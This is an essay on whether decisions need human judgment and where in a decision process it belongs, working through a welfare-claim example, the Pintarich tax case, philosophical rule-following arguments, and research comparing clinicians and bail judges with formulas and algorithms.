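# Human judgment in decision-making: whether it is necessary and where in the process it belongs

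## What do "decision", "judgment" and "stage" mean?

Human judgment in decision-making is the weighing people do when they must decide what to do and no available rule gives the answer. A doctor uses it to choose between two treatments with different risks, a judge to set a sentence, and a civil servant to work out whether an unusual case falls under a regulation. Institutions have long replaced some of this weighing with procedure, which is cheaper and more uniform, and software now lets them replace much more of it. Many lawmakers, professionals and philosophers have responded by asking that a human stay involved. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reasons: a person can catch a machine's errors, somebody remains accountable, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act require oversight of high-risk systems.

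People who make that request often treat two questions as one. The first is whether a decision needs a human judge at all. The second is whether that judge, if needed, has to act at a set point, such as final approval, or at whatever point suits the case.

### Decision and judgment

A decision is made when a person, a group or a procedure settles what to do in a case. This definition deliberately doesn't require a human chooser. If it did, software could refuse a benefit without anyone looking at the file and no decision would have occurred, so the definition alone would settle whether decisions need a human judge. *Making Choices Rational* studies how ideas about deciding passed between research on organisations and early artificial intelligence. It reports that Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who worked in both fields, defined a decision as choosing between alternatives and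 took the chooser to be an individual even inside a large organisation. Langley, Mintzberg and colleagues (1995) take a decision to be a commitment to action, and they doubt that a distinct, identifiable choice always lies behind one.

Judgment is a narrower term than decision and means weighing reasons or values to reach a conclusion that no existing rule settles. Comparing a declared income with a legal limit requires no judgment. Working out whether two people who share a flat live as a couple may require a lot, if the law lists signs to look for but leaves open how much each one counts. A new rule can also change who exercises judgment. If a welfare office adopts a points table for cohabitation, whoever draws up the table exercises judgment, and the clerk only adds up the points.

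Simon expected the boundary to move a long way. *Making Choices Rational* recounts his belief that the implicit rules of human decision-making could be made explicit, so that a person or a machine could follow them. The economist Frank Knight had earlier described cases where this is hard to do. Pomerol and Adam (2008), in *Understanding Human Decision Making*, cite his distinction between risk, where probabilities can guide a choice, and uncertainty, where the situation is too unusual for statistics to help. Benefit claims are mostly cases of risk, because they are numerous and similar, but a big office will also receive some that resemble nothing in its files.

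### Two claims

The necessity claim is that a decision, or at least a good or legitimate one, requires human judgment somewhere. This claim has three versions. The conceptual version is that nothing counts as a decision without a human judge. On this view, software that stops a payment doesn't literally decide anything, just as a thermostat doesn't when it switches off a boiler. The quality version is that procedures can decide, but do it worse when no person judges. The legitimacy version is that an automatic refusal could wrong a claimant even if it were perfectly accurate, because the state owed her a human judge.

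These versions need different kinds of support. A trial that compares error rates bears on the quality version but not on the conceptual one. An analysis of the verb "decide" can't establish whether more caseworkers in a welfare office would mean fewer mistakes. Someone who holds the legitimacy version can accept that the machine makes fewer mistakes and still object to it, which is why arguments about accuracy often fail to persuade them.

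The statistician Leonard Savage separated the actions a decision maker controls from the events she does not. Pomerol and Adam illustrate this with a man who goes for a walk under heavy cloud without an umbrella and stays dry. He chose badly and was lucky. Likewise, an office that grants a claim on sound evidence has not decided badly merely because the evidence later proves false. To judge whether one way of deciding is worse than another, one has to compare how they perform over many claims, given the losses from paying mistaken claims and from turning down good ones, which can be expressed in figures.

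The fixed-stage claim is that human judgment must come at one particular stage of every decision process. A decision process is the whole run of stages from setting aims, through gathering and assessing information, to choice, execution and review. Write $J(d,s)$ for "a person exercises judgment at stage $s$ of decision $d$", and read "decision" as "good decision" or "legitimate decision" where the version calls for it. The necessity claim then requires the formula on the left, and the fixed-stage claim the formula on the right:

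$$\forall d\,\exists s\; J(d,s) \qquad\qquad \exists s\,\forall d\; J(d,s)$$

The necessity claim says that every decision has some stage at which a person judges, while the fixed-stage claim says that there is one particular stage at which a person judges in every decision. The fixed-stage claim implies the necessity claim, but the reverse does not hold. Similarly, every employee may need a day off each week without all of them needing the same day. A critic can therefore reject the fixed-stage claim and still accept the necessity claim, whereas a defender of the fixed-stage claim must give a further reason why the judgment has to occur at the stage she names.

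### A benefit claim, from statute to appeal

For example, a woman who works irregular shifts might apply to a welfare office for a housing benefit. Her claim may be mistaken, perhaps because she averaged her wages over the wrong months.

Long before she applied, a legislature decided whom the benefit is for, what the income limit is, and how much the office should prioritize catching errors over paying quickly. This is upstream judgment, which people exercise before a case arises by setting aims, rules, weights or limits. The legislators made judgments about claimants in general, without knowing of her.

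The office then gathers her form, payslips and tax record as evidence. A data link can fetch most of this automatically. A caseworker handling the file could instead judge what else is worth asking for, such as a letter from the employer. That would be case-level judgment, which is judgment about one case made with its facts in view.

The claim then gets a risk score, an estimate of how likely it is to contain an error. Calculating the score takes no judgment, but analysts had to choose what goes into it, and a manager had to choose the level above which a claim gets a closer look. These are again upstream judgments, made by people much further from public view than a legislature. A caseworker could also use her judgment on the individual claim at this point, and set the score aside because she knows that shift workers' pay varies from month to month.

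Then the office grants or refuses the claim, in one of several ways. A caseworker can read each file and reach her own view, or software can grant the low-scoring claims and leave her the rest. Software can also propose a refusal, which a supervisor checks before the letter goes out. This last arrangement is final review, a human check of a proposed outcome just before it takes effect. Even when both can refuse a claim, the supervisor's work differs from the caseworker's because the supervisor starts from a proposed outcome.

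Payment is usually mechanical, but someone may have to judge whether to pay at once or hold the money while a query is resolved.

Finally, if the woman appeals against a refusal, a tribunal hears her case. Its members can judge it on the facts, sometimes including facts the office never had. But by then she may have gone months without the money, and the tribunal hears only from claimants who know how to appeal and have the energy to.

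### Simon's phases

Simon (1960), in *The New Science of Management Decision*, divided deciding into three phases. *Intelligence* is looking for occasions that call for a decision and collecting information about them. *Design* is working out possible courses of action, and *choice* is picking one. A later version adds a fourth phase, review. Pomerol and Adam explain that the early phases constrain the later ones, since an action must be identified before anyone can choose it. In the welfare office, the evidence and the risk score belong to intelligence. Hardly any design happens once the claim is in, because the statute has already narrowed the options to granting, refusing and asking for more papers. A caseworker may still think of another option, such as paying an undisputed part now.

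Simon complained that popular images of deciding falsify it by dwelling on the final moment. Pomerol and Adam give Caesar at the Rubicon as an example of what he wanted to get away from. Two of Simon's other remarks complicate the division of decisions into stages. He wrote that each phase can count as a decision in its own right, and he said of carrying decisions out, in a line that Pomerol and Adam quote, "Executing policy, then, is indistinguishable from making more detailed policy".

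If he was right, what counts as a stage depends on how finely one divides the process. Asking the employer for a letter is part of the intelligence phase of the benefit claim, but it is also the choice phase of a smaller decision about evidence. Anyone who wants a person at "the choice stage" therefore has to say which decision they mean.

Other researchers who study organisations doubt that decisions are made in orderly phases. *Making Choices Rational* contrasts Simon with Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, whose 1972 "garbage can" model describes organisations where problems, solutions and participants move about separately and come together when there is an opportunity to make a choice. It also cites Robert Burgelman's research on the chip maker Intel, where strategy had changed through internal rules and processes long before management formally decided to change it. Decisions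 in a welfare office are more orderly, since the law sets most of the steps and their order. Even so, the Intel case suggests that a decision may not have been made by the person who signs it.

### Four functions to automate

Engineers wanted a division that would help them choose what to automate. An older scheme by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked automation on a single scale of ten levels. At the lowest level, the machine offers no help. Further up, it acts if a person approves, then acts unless a person vetoes within a limited time. At the highest level, it acts without any human involvement. But a single level can't show that a system does some jobs alone and others hardly at all.

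Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. In one office, software might pull the records, compute the score and issue the payments, while a caseworker chooses whether to grant the claim. In a second office, caseworkers might interview every claimant and assess the evidence by hand, then enter their findings into a program that grants or refuses the claim by formula. Both offices are partly automated, but people select the action in the first, while in the second they acquire and analyse the information. Parasuraman and colleagues add that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. For example,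 the caseworker in the first office used to meet claimants and now reads scores.

The two schemes line up with the benefit claim roughly as follows.

| Stage of the benefit claim | Phase in Simon's scheme | Function in Parasuraman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting aims by statute | Mostly design, done in advance | None |
| Gathering evidence | Intelligence | Acquiring information |
| Scoring risk | Intelligence | Analysing information |
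| Granting or refusing | Choice | Selecting an action |
| Paying | Execution, for Simon a further round of deciding | Carrying out the action |
| Hearing an appeal | Review | None |

The empty cells matter for deciding where people belong. The four functions cover only a system's work on a case, so they leave out the legislator who wrote the rules and the tribunal that may undo the result. A designer who looked only at these functions could conclude that a process involved no human judgment, even if people exercised plenty of it before and after the system handled the case.

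### In the loop and on the loop

Public debate mostly uses cruder terms. A person is *in the loop* when she approves each action before the system takes it, and *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while she monitors it and can step in. Usage varies, however. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) defines "in the loop" more broadly, as active involvement in which people guide or correct a system's outputs in real time. Its example is a researcher who checks which patients an AI system has picked for a clinical trial. Its example of "on the loop" is software that processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes the difficult ones to a person. The paper also uses *human in command* for ultimate authority over a system, but its example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a system's safety predictions, which is hard to tell apart from being in the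 loop.

None of these terms specifies a stage. In control engineering, a loop is a circuit of sensing, acting and sensing again, with no first or last step. "Approves each action" could refer to several stages, because fetching a tax record, flagging a claim, refusing it and stopping a payment are all actions. A caseworker who approves every request for records and a supervisor who approves every refusal are both in the loop, but they judge different things on different evidence.

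Faas and colleagues note that individuals or institutions can oversee a system during its design, while it runs, or in a later inspection. Even while it runs, overseers can apply their judgment in different places. In their workshops, small groups of psychologists and computer scientists, all with the same role and instructions, oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or about fifteen seconds an answer for anyone who tried to check them all. Many tried, and found it ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about other approaches, such as concentrating on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the system tended to misjudge.

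The stage at which a person is involved also affects what she can do. Faas and colleagues use four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and others: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over one's own conduct, and the will to do the job properly. A supervisor on final review in the welfare office has the power to intervene. But if her screen shows a score and a proposed refusal, and the payslips are stored in a separate system, she may know very little about whether she should.

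## Can there be a decision without a human judge?

According to the conceptual version of the necessity claim, nothing counts as a decision unless a person judges. Definitions alone can't settle whether this is true. A better test is to take cases that look like decisions without a judge and ask who settled what, and when, in each one.

### A lottery, a vote and a tax formula

In December 1969 American officials drew birth dates from a glass jar to set the order in which young men would be drafted. The first date drawn was 14 September. That settled whether men born that day would be drafted before men born the day after, although nobody had considered anything about either group.

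A defender of the conceptual version might say that Congress and President Nixon made the real decision earlier, when they chose to hold a lottery. They certainly exercised judgment, but they settled only that a draw would fix the order. They did not decide in November to call up men born on 14 September first. A defender might also reply that people draw lots to avoid deciding. This is partly right, since a draw supplies no reason for preferring one man to another. If "decide" means "settle for a reason", the lottery decided nothing. But men still went to war because of it, and it's hard to see how any question about their treatment depends on whether we call it a decision.

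A vote involves plenty of human judgment. The electorate has decided once the polls close, even though nobody knows the result until the tellers have counted the ballots. But a group can reach a conclusion that no individual reaches. Christian List and Philip Pettit analyse such cases in *Group Agency* (2011). Suppose a tribunal of three hears the shift worker's appeal, and the law entitles her to the benefit only if she meets three conditions.

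| | Income below the limit? | Genuine tenancy? | Lives alone? | Entitled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the tribunal votes on each condition separately, it grants the benefit even though every member thinks the claimant isn't entitled to it. The tribunal has plainly decided her appeal. Someone who holds that every decision needs a human judge can reply that people's judgments went into the result. But that is a much weaker claim, because people's judgments also go into a scoring program that engineers have trained on caseworkers' past decisions.

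The tax formula is easier to reconcile with the conceptual version. Once legislators have set a rate, the tax on a given income follows, and there seems to be nothing left to decide about the individual taxpayer. Australia's Department of Health, Disability and Ageing takes this view of what it calls self-executing provisions. Its *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), for a bill on disability support, explains that such provisions produce an outcome by operation of law and involve no administrative decision. So the formula isn't a decision without a judge, because the legislature settled the tax on every income in advance, though someone may still have to decide whether a particular payment counts as income. A risk model falls somewhere between the formula and the lottery. Its output follows from its numerical weights as strictly as tax follows from a rate, but training produced those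 weights and no legislator or analyst chose them.

### Pintarich and the unread letter

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia had to rule on what counts as a decision. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years' tax returns late and owed about $1.16 million, of which roughly $821,000 was tax and the other $335,000 was interest. Legislation imposes interest on unpaid tax, but the tax commissioner can waive it. In November 2014 Pintarich's accountant asked for a full waiver.

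The request went to an officer named Celantano. He spoke to Pintarich in early December, but they understood their agreement differently. According to Celantano's note, Pintarich would pay the tax in full while the office went on considering the interest. Celantano then typed some details into one of hundreds of templates, and a computer generated a letter that was sent in the deputy commissioner's name. In it, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, which it described as including estimated interest. Celantano hadn't read the letter and could never explain how the sentence about interest got into it. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The office later told him that the letter had been a mistake, and in May 2016 it waived only a small part of the interest.

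Pintarich argued that the office had already used its power to waive the interest and couldn't use it again. All three appeal judges read the letter as he did, as an agreement to take the lump sum in full settlement. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that nobody had decided to waive the interest. Such a decision, they said, needs a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. The two judges accepted that people might think the result unfair, but thought such a mix-up would rarely happen.

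Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that a decision usually, but not always, involves a mental process. In one of his examples, two organisers had applied to the Shire of Broome, in Western Australia, to hold beach polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. A court held that the shire had refused one application by granting the other, even if no official had considered the refusal. Kerr's test was whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see the outward act as a decision. He compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error, and signs it unread. That official has made a decision, though not the one he intended. Kerr added that the expectation of a human mental process was quickly becoming outdated because government departments already relied on automated systems to decide cases in bulk.

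*Pintarich* supports the conceptual version less than it may seem to. The majority considered one power in one tax statute and accepted that their general description of a decision might not fit every issue. The case also didn't involve a fully automated system, since a person was handling the request and hadn't finished.

Kerr's distinction between a merely purported decision and no decision at all is also useful outside tax law. People who challenge an official decision usually claim that it is invalid, for example because the official misread the law. An invalid decision can still have effects until a court sets it aside, and the person it affects can ask a court to do so. In Kerr's example, a tax demand from a dog catcher is no decision at all, and its recipient can safely ignore it. If a statute requires a human officer and a program refuses the claim instead, a critic can call the refusal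 an invalid decision. If she accepts the conceptual version, she must say that no decision exists, and this may hurt the person it seems to protect. Pintarich lost because the court found no decision that he could rely on. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, warned that unless legal doctrine changed, people harmed by automated errors might have few ways to get redress.

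The High Court refused to hear a further appeal on 17 October 2018 because it had insufficient prospects of success (The Tax Institute, 2018). Legislators had let computers make decisions under 46 provisions in Australian statutes by 2024, according to Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*. Australia's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026) followed in August 2026. In July, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing described the bill as allowing the chief executive of the disability scheme to arrange for a computer program to take actions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind. The law then treats the program's action as the chief executive's own.

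Parliament can't give a program a state of mind by statute, but it can give the program's output the standing of a decision. This suggests that the mental process in *Pintarich* is a requirement of Australian administrative law that Parliament can drop. If it were part of the meaning of "decision", no statute could remove it. A defender of the view that it is part of the meaning will point to the words "treats as", which lawmakers use for legal fictions, such as treating a company as a person. But the fiction here is about who acted. The bill defined administrative action to include making a decision, and it described the program as taking that action before attributing it to the chief executive.

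### The regress of rules

A more philosophical argument for the conceptual version comes from Immanuel Kant. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A132–134/B171–174), he described judgment as the ability to tell whether something falls under a rule, and he argued that no set of rules could replace it. The argument, extended to human judges, goes like this:

1. To apply a rule to a case, one must determine whether the case falls under the rule.
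2. If one uses a further rule to determine this, one must determine whether the case falls under that further rule.
3. The same is true of every rule one adds, so nobody can get from a rule to a case by rules alone.
4. People do apply rules to cases. At some point, therefore, they rely on something other than a rule, and this is judgment.
5. Only people can judge.
6. Therefore every decision under a rule needs a human judge.

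Kant's passage supports the first four steps. He considered judgment a talent that people can practise but can't learn from instructions. A doctor, a judge or a statesman may know many excellent rules and still misapply them, because they lack either the talent or training on examples and real work. The conclusion also depends on the fifth step, which is an addition to what Kant says.

The best-known legal example of the problem comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who imagined a rule forbidding vehicles in a public park in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958). The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of general terms "open texture". Canons of interpretation help lawyers with doubtful cases, but Hart pointed out that these are also general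 rules whose words need interpreting. To decide whether a child may use an electric toy car in the park, someone has to weigh the peace of the park against the child's enjoyment.

Hart believed that most cases are clear and need no such weighing. Lon Fuller, an American critic, doubted that one can identify the clear cases without thinking about what a rule is for. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he asked whether Hart's rule would stop local patriots from mounting a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet the rule's purpose hardly seems to cover it. If Fuller is right, somebody must judge whether a case is routine before treating it as routine, which supports the conceptual version.

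Ludwig Wittgenstein answered a similar problem differently. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a pupil learns to add 2 repeatedly and does well up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. He can misread any further explanation too. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp in what they do when they follow the rule or break it. When justifications run out, a trained person simply carries on. On this account, the regress ends in training and shared practice, so nobody needs to weigh how to apply the rule each time.

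### What the regress proves

The regress shows that rules don't apply themselves. An office that adopts a more detailed manual still needs something to apply it to each case. But Kant's "judgment" covers far more than weighing reasons or values where no rule gives the answer. A clerk who sees that a number on a payslip is an income, and that it exceeds the limit, has used judgment in Kant's sense without weighing anything. The regress therefore can't establish that every decision needs weighing.

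The argument also doesn't establish that the applier must be human. Something has to respond correctly to cases without consulting another rule, and a mechanical adding machine appears to do that through the movement of its gears. Saul Kripke (1982), in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, offers a good reply for those who think the applier must be human. Machines jam and wear out, and the designer's intentions, not the machine's physical makeup, determine whether a strange result is a malfunction or the correct output of an odd function. So perhaps people use the machine to follow a rule that it doesn't follow itself.

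This answer requires people, but only to set the standard of correctness. They can do that when they design the machine or inspect its results, so they needn't be present for each sum. The human pupil is in a similar position. The practice of the people who taught him makes 1004 a mistake, even if he is alone when he writes it.

The people who judge needn't do so in each case. A park authority that bans vehicles could rule that anything with a number plate is a vehicle, and have a camera operate the gate. It would then have exercised its judgment once, when it made the rule. Hart pointed out that rule-makers who do this prejudge future cases they know nothing about. The gate would shut out an ambulance and let in a noisy quad bike without plates. These would be bad decisions, and they might be a strong reason to keep a warden, but they would still be decisions because they would settle what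 gets into the park.

The Australian disability law works in much the same way. Before a program can make an evaluative determination, the chief executive must publish an instrument listing circumstances in which the answer is always yes or always no. The program must be able to detect these circumstances objectively. Every other case goes to a person. For instance, the scheme may pay a claim only if the chief executive is "satisfied" that someone filed it in time. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing counts satisfaction as a state of mind, but a computer can check a filing date. The program therefore makes evaluative determinations only in cases that need no state of mind in practice, because the chief executive has already done the evaluating.

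The same regress arises with that list. To send an unusual claim to a person, the program must recognise that the claim is unusual, and no list can guarantee this. Like Fuller's truck, a claim might match every circumstance on the list and still be one that the people who wrote it would have wanted a person to see. The department allows for errors of this general kind, and the chief executive can replace the program's decision, for example when the program relied on incomplete data or missed something relevant. This is judgment about an individual case, but it happens only after the program has decided, and in most cases it won't happen.

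### Do machines judge?

A decision that needs judgment needs a human judge only if people alone can judge. *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), by Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, is one of the best-known defences of a similar view. Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which can be reduced to calculation and therefore programmed, from choosing, which takes judgment. He thought that people acquire judgment by having bodies, growing up in families and belonging to a culture, and that no one could make all of this explicit. He also thought that any intelligence a computer had would be alien to human concerns.

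Weizenbaum is an odd source to cite for the conceptual version, however, because in his vocabulary computers do decide. His main conclusion was that people ought not to give computers certain jobs, including a judge's. He was responding in part to John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, who had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy stood by the remark in a hostile review, *An Unreasonable Book* (1976), provided we had enough time to tell it. Even if McCarthy were right, Weizenbaum's moral objection would still stand, because it doesn't depend on what a computer can be told.

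In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Brian Cantwell Smith (2019) distinguishes reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is the calculation that computers excel at, including finding patterns in huge amounts of data. Judgment is deliberate thought that is grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action and suits the situation. To judge, a system must tell its representations from the world they represent and care about getting the world right, so that it treats a mismatch as its own failure. A program that scores the shift worker's claim manipulates numbers that represent her, but by Smith's standard it doesn't care whether she exists or can pay her rent. Smith thinks existing approaches to AI don't lead to judgment, but he doesn't claim that only a human body could support it.

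Functional accounts of agency require less. Daniel Dennett (1987), in *The Intentional Stance*, held that a system has beliefs and aims if one can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing them to it. List and Pettit require an agent to represent its surroundings, to have aims, and to act on both, and their simplest example is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. On this kind of view, one can test whether a program judges by changing the reasons it is given and checking how it responds, and a program that gives the same answer whatever it is told fails the test. For example, it might be told that the shift worker averaged her wages over the wrong months. If it recalculates, requests the missing payslips and drops the suspicion of fraud, it has done what a caseworker would call judging.

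Recent philosophers have tried to keep the functional insight without claiming that machines have minds like ours. Luciano Floridi (2025), in *AI as Agency without Intelligence*, argues that AI systems have a new form of agency, which doesn't require intelligence. David Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes "quasi-beliefs" to a system if we can interpret it as behaving like a believer, and leaves open whether it really believes anything. Both proposals would allow a program to settle a claim in response to reasons, but they don't meet Smith's requirement, since a program may have a quasi-belief about the rent without caring about it.

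Brennan and colleagues, who work on technology policy at an Australian university, raise a more practical objection. They argue that simple automated systems put people into fixed categories that ignore individual differences, and that more sophisticated AI relies on patterns in data and can rarely assess one person's circumstances with nuance. This claim about how well machines perform might stop being true as the systems improve, so it can't support the premise that only people can judge, which is supposed to hold however good the machines become.

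Smith's standard is the best candidate for a sense of "judgment" that today's machines fail to meet. But Smith presents judgment as an ideal and accepts that people often fall short of it too, which is a problem for the conceptual version. A caseworker who turns down forty claims in a morning, bored and indifferent to every applicant, isn't exercising judgment in this sense. If a decision required it, she would have decided nothing, and the applicants would have no refusals to appeal.

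## Do people judge individual cases better than rules and models do?

Even if the bored caseworker isn't judging in Smith's sense, someone can count how many of her forty refusals were mistaken and compare that with how many mistakes a formula would have made on the same files. The quality version of the necessity claim, that procedures decide worse when no person judges, depends on comparisons like this. Psychologists have made them since the middle of the last century. They have mostly studied predictions, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend or a student will do well, because a prediction eventually turns out right or wrong.

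### Clinicians against formulas

The American psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a forecast. A clinician reads the file, perhaps interviews the person, and forms an opinion. A formula or table combines the facts mechanically, so everyone who uses it gets the same answer. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two methods, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

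*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald, Lebow and colleagues (2000), covered 136 studies in medicine, mental health, education and other fields. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, while clinicians were clearly more accurate in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties. Meehl put the exceptions at no more than 5% in a later preface, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In the meta-analysis, experience didn't help the clinicians much, and they did relatively worse when they had interview material.

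A 10% advantage is modest, and there were a lot of ties. But even a tie counts against the quality version.

People seem to do better against rules in diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) covered studies that compared doctors with a scoring rule on the same patients, and concluded that the rules were rarely superior. Usually one side missed fewer diagnoses and the other raised fewer false alarms. A hospital therefore can't use an average over 136 studies from many fields to decide whether to replace its doctors' opinions with a particular rule. The philosophers Bishop and Trout, however, argued from the older research that experts facing high-stakes judgments would often do better to ignore most of the evidence and use a formula simple enough for a bright child.

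### Equal weights

Even a very simple formula can predict better than people do. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes distinguished proper from improper linear models. Both multiply each predictor by a weight and add up the results. In a proper model, a statistician picks the weights that best fit past cases. In an improper model, the weights are chosen some other way, and may all be equal. In one of Dawes's examples, professors at the University of Oregon rated graduate students some years after admission. The admissions committee's original ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with these later ones. For an equally weighted sum of the students' test scores, grades and undergraduate college's quality, the correlation was 0.48. Even a proper model had a correlation of only 0.38 when tested on students it hadn't been fitted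 to.

One of Dawes's models predicts whether a couple is happy from how often they have sex and how often they argue. In one set of data that Harford (2026) describes in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of 30 happy couples did the reverse.

A welfare office could use the same method to decide which claims to check first. Suppose its staff think that mistakes are more likely when a claimant has had many jobs or addresses, and less likely when payslips confirm most of her income. They express each figure as a distance from the average claimant, in standard deviations, so that jobs and percentages become comparable. The score is then

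$$\text{score} = z_{\text{jobs}} - z_{\text{payslips}} + z_{\text{addresses}}$$

| | Jobs | Income confirmed by payslips | Addresses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First claimant | +1.5 | +1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second claimant | −0.5 | −2.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |

The office should check the second claim first. Because every warning sign counts equally, no one had to estimate how much more a missing payslip matters than a change of address. Equal weights also avoid a problem with weights fitted to a small sample, which partly reflect chance patterns in that sample.

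However, someone had to choose the three variables and the sign in front of each. If the staff had wrongly believed that payslips go with mistakes, the scores would have been 2.5 and −2.0, and the office would have checked the wrong claim first. Dawes insisted that people are good at knowing which variables matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them in their heads. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) had already reported that linear models with random weights beat real judges. But only the size of the weights was random, since a person had fixed their direction. His results are therefore also evidence for human judgment in choosing variables and their signs, but they give no reason to have a caseworker reconsider each score.

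### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known reason for letting a person override a formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible who knew this would drop the formula's prediction. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred in the data used to build it. Adding variables would still leave out other rare but decisive facts.

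The example proves that a person can sometimes beat a formula. Whether people gain by having permission to depart from it is another matter, because they will also depart from it when nothing is broken. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and a person reverses $k$ of them. If the formula was wrong in a fraction $q$ of those cases, the number of correct predictions changes by

$$kq - k(1-q) = k(2q-1)$$

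A person who reverses a formula's predictions has to be right more than half the time to improve its accuracy. If the formula is right 80% of the time and she reverses ten predictions at random, she can expect to correct two mistakes and introduce eight. The better the formula, the better she must be at telling real exceptions from apparent ones. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, concluded that clinicians generally weren't good enough at this because they saw too many exceptions.

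Later research mostly supports this. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang summarise some of it in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). Managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees. Most doctors who departed from guidelines on treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable reason in the patient's condition. But doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients, which may mean that experts know when to ignore them.

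### Bail judges and the defendants they detain

Angelova and colleagues' own study is about bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. A judge there decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and the law allows her to consider only the risk that he will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. She gets a report with two risk scores and a recommendation, which she can override. The scores come from a simple points system based on facts such as the defendant's age and earlier convictions. The judge also has information that the scores don't include, such as details of the charge and what she notices in court.

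Researchers can't directly compare a judge's failures with an algorithm's, because they know the outcomes only for people whom a judge released. If a judge detains a man whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out how he would have behaved. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

Missing outcomes can easily reverse a result. For example, a judge might release 80 of 100 defendants, of whom 12 misbehave, a rate of 15%. The algorithm would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people, 9 of whom misbehaved. The judge jailed the other ten, so we don't know how they would have behaved. If none of them would have misbehaved, the algorithm's rate is 9 in 80, or about 11%, which is better than the judge's. If all ten would have, its rate is 19 in 80, or about 24%, which is much worse. Angelova and colleagues applied these two extreme assumptions to their real data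 and found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

To narrow this down, they relied on the fact that the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Lenient judges released most of the people with low scores. By following how misconduct changed between stricter and more lenient judges, the researchers could extrapolate to an imaginary judge who released everyone below a given score. They then compared each real judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. Otherwise a judge could have looked skilled merely because she detained more people. If $M_j$ is the rate of misconduct among the defendants judge $j$ releases, and $M_{s(j)}$ is the estimated rate if the algorithm had picked the same number, the difference

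$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

is positive when the judge's discretion makes matters worse.

Judges' discretion to override the algorithm raised misconduct for 90% of the judges, while the other 10% beat the algorithm. On average, discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

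Some bail cases do involve rare, important facts that a model misses, and a few judges can recognize them. A court that wanted to give only those judges discretion would struggle to identify them, because their experience, demographics and politics were much like their colleagues'. The only notable difference was that they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The court would need each judge's record, corrected for the fact that no one can observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

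These estimates depend on the extrapolation, although several versions of it gave similar results. They also depend on the judges having a single aim. A judge who detained a low-risk man for a reason other than risk would count as a bad predictor, even if she had predicted his behaviour perfectly. Angelova and colleagues think this unlikely to explain their findings, because bail law forbids other aims. At sentencing, however, a judge may legitimately pursue several aims at once.

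### Language models and federal judges

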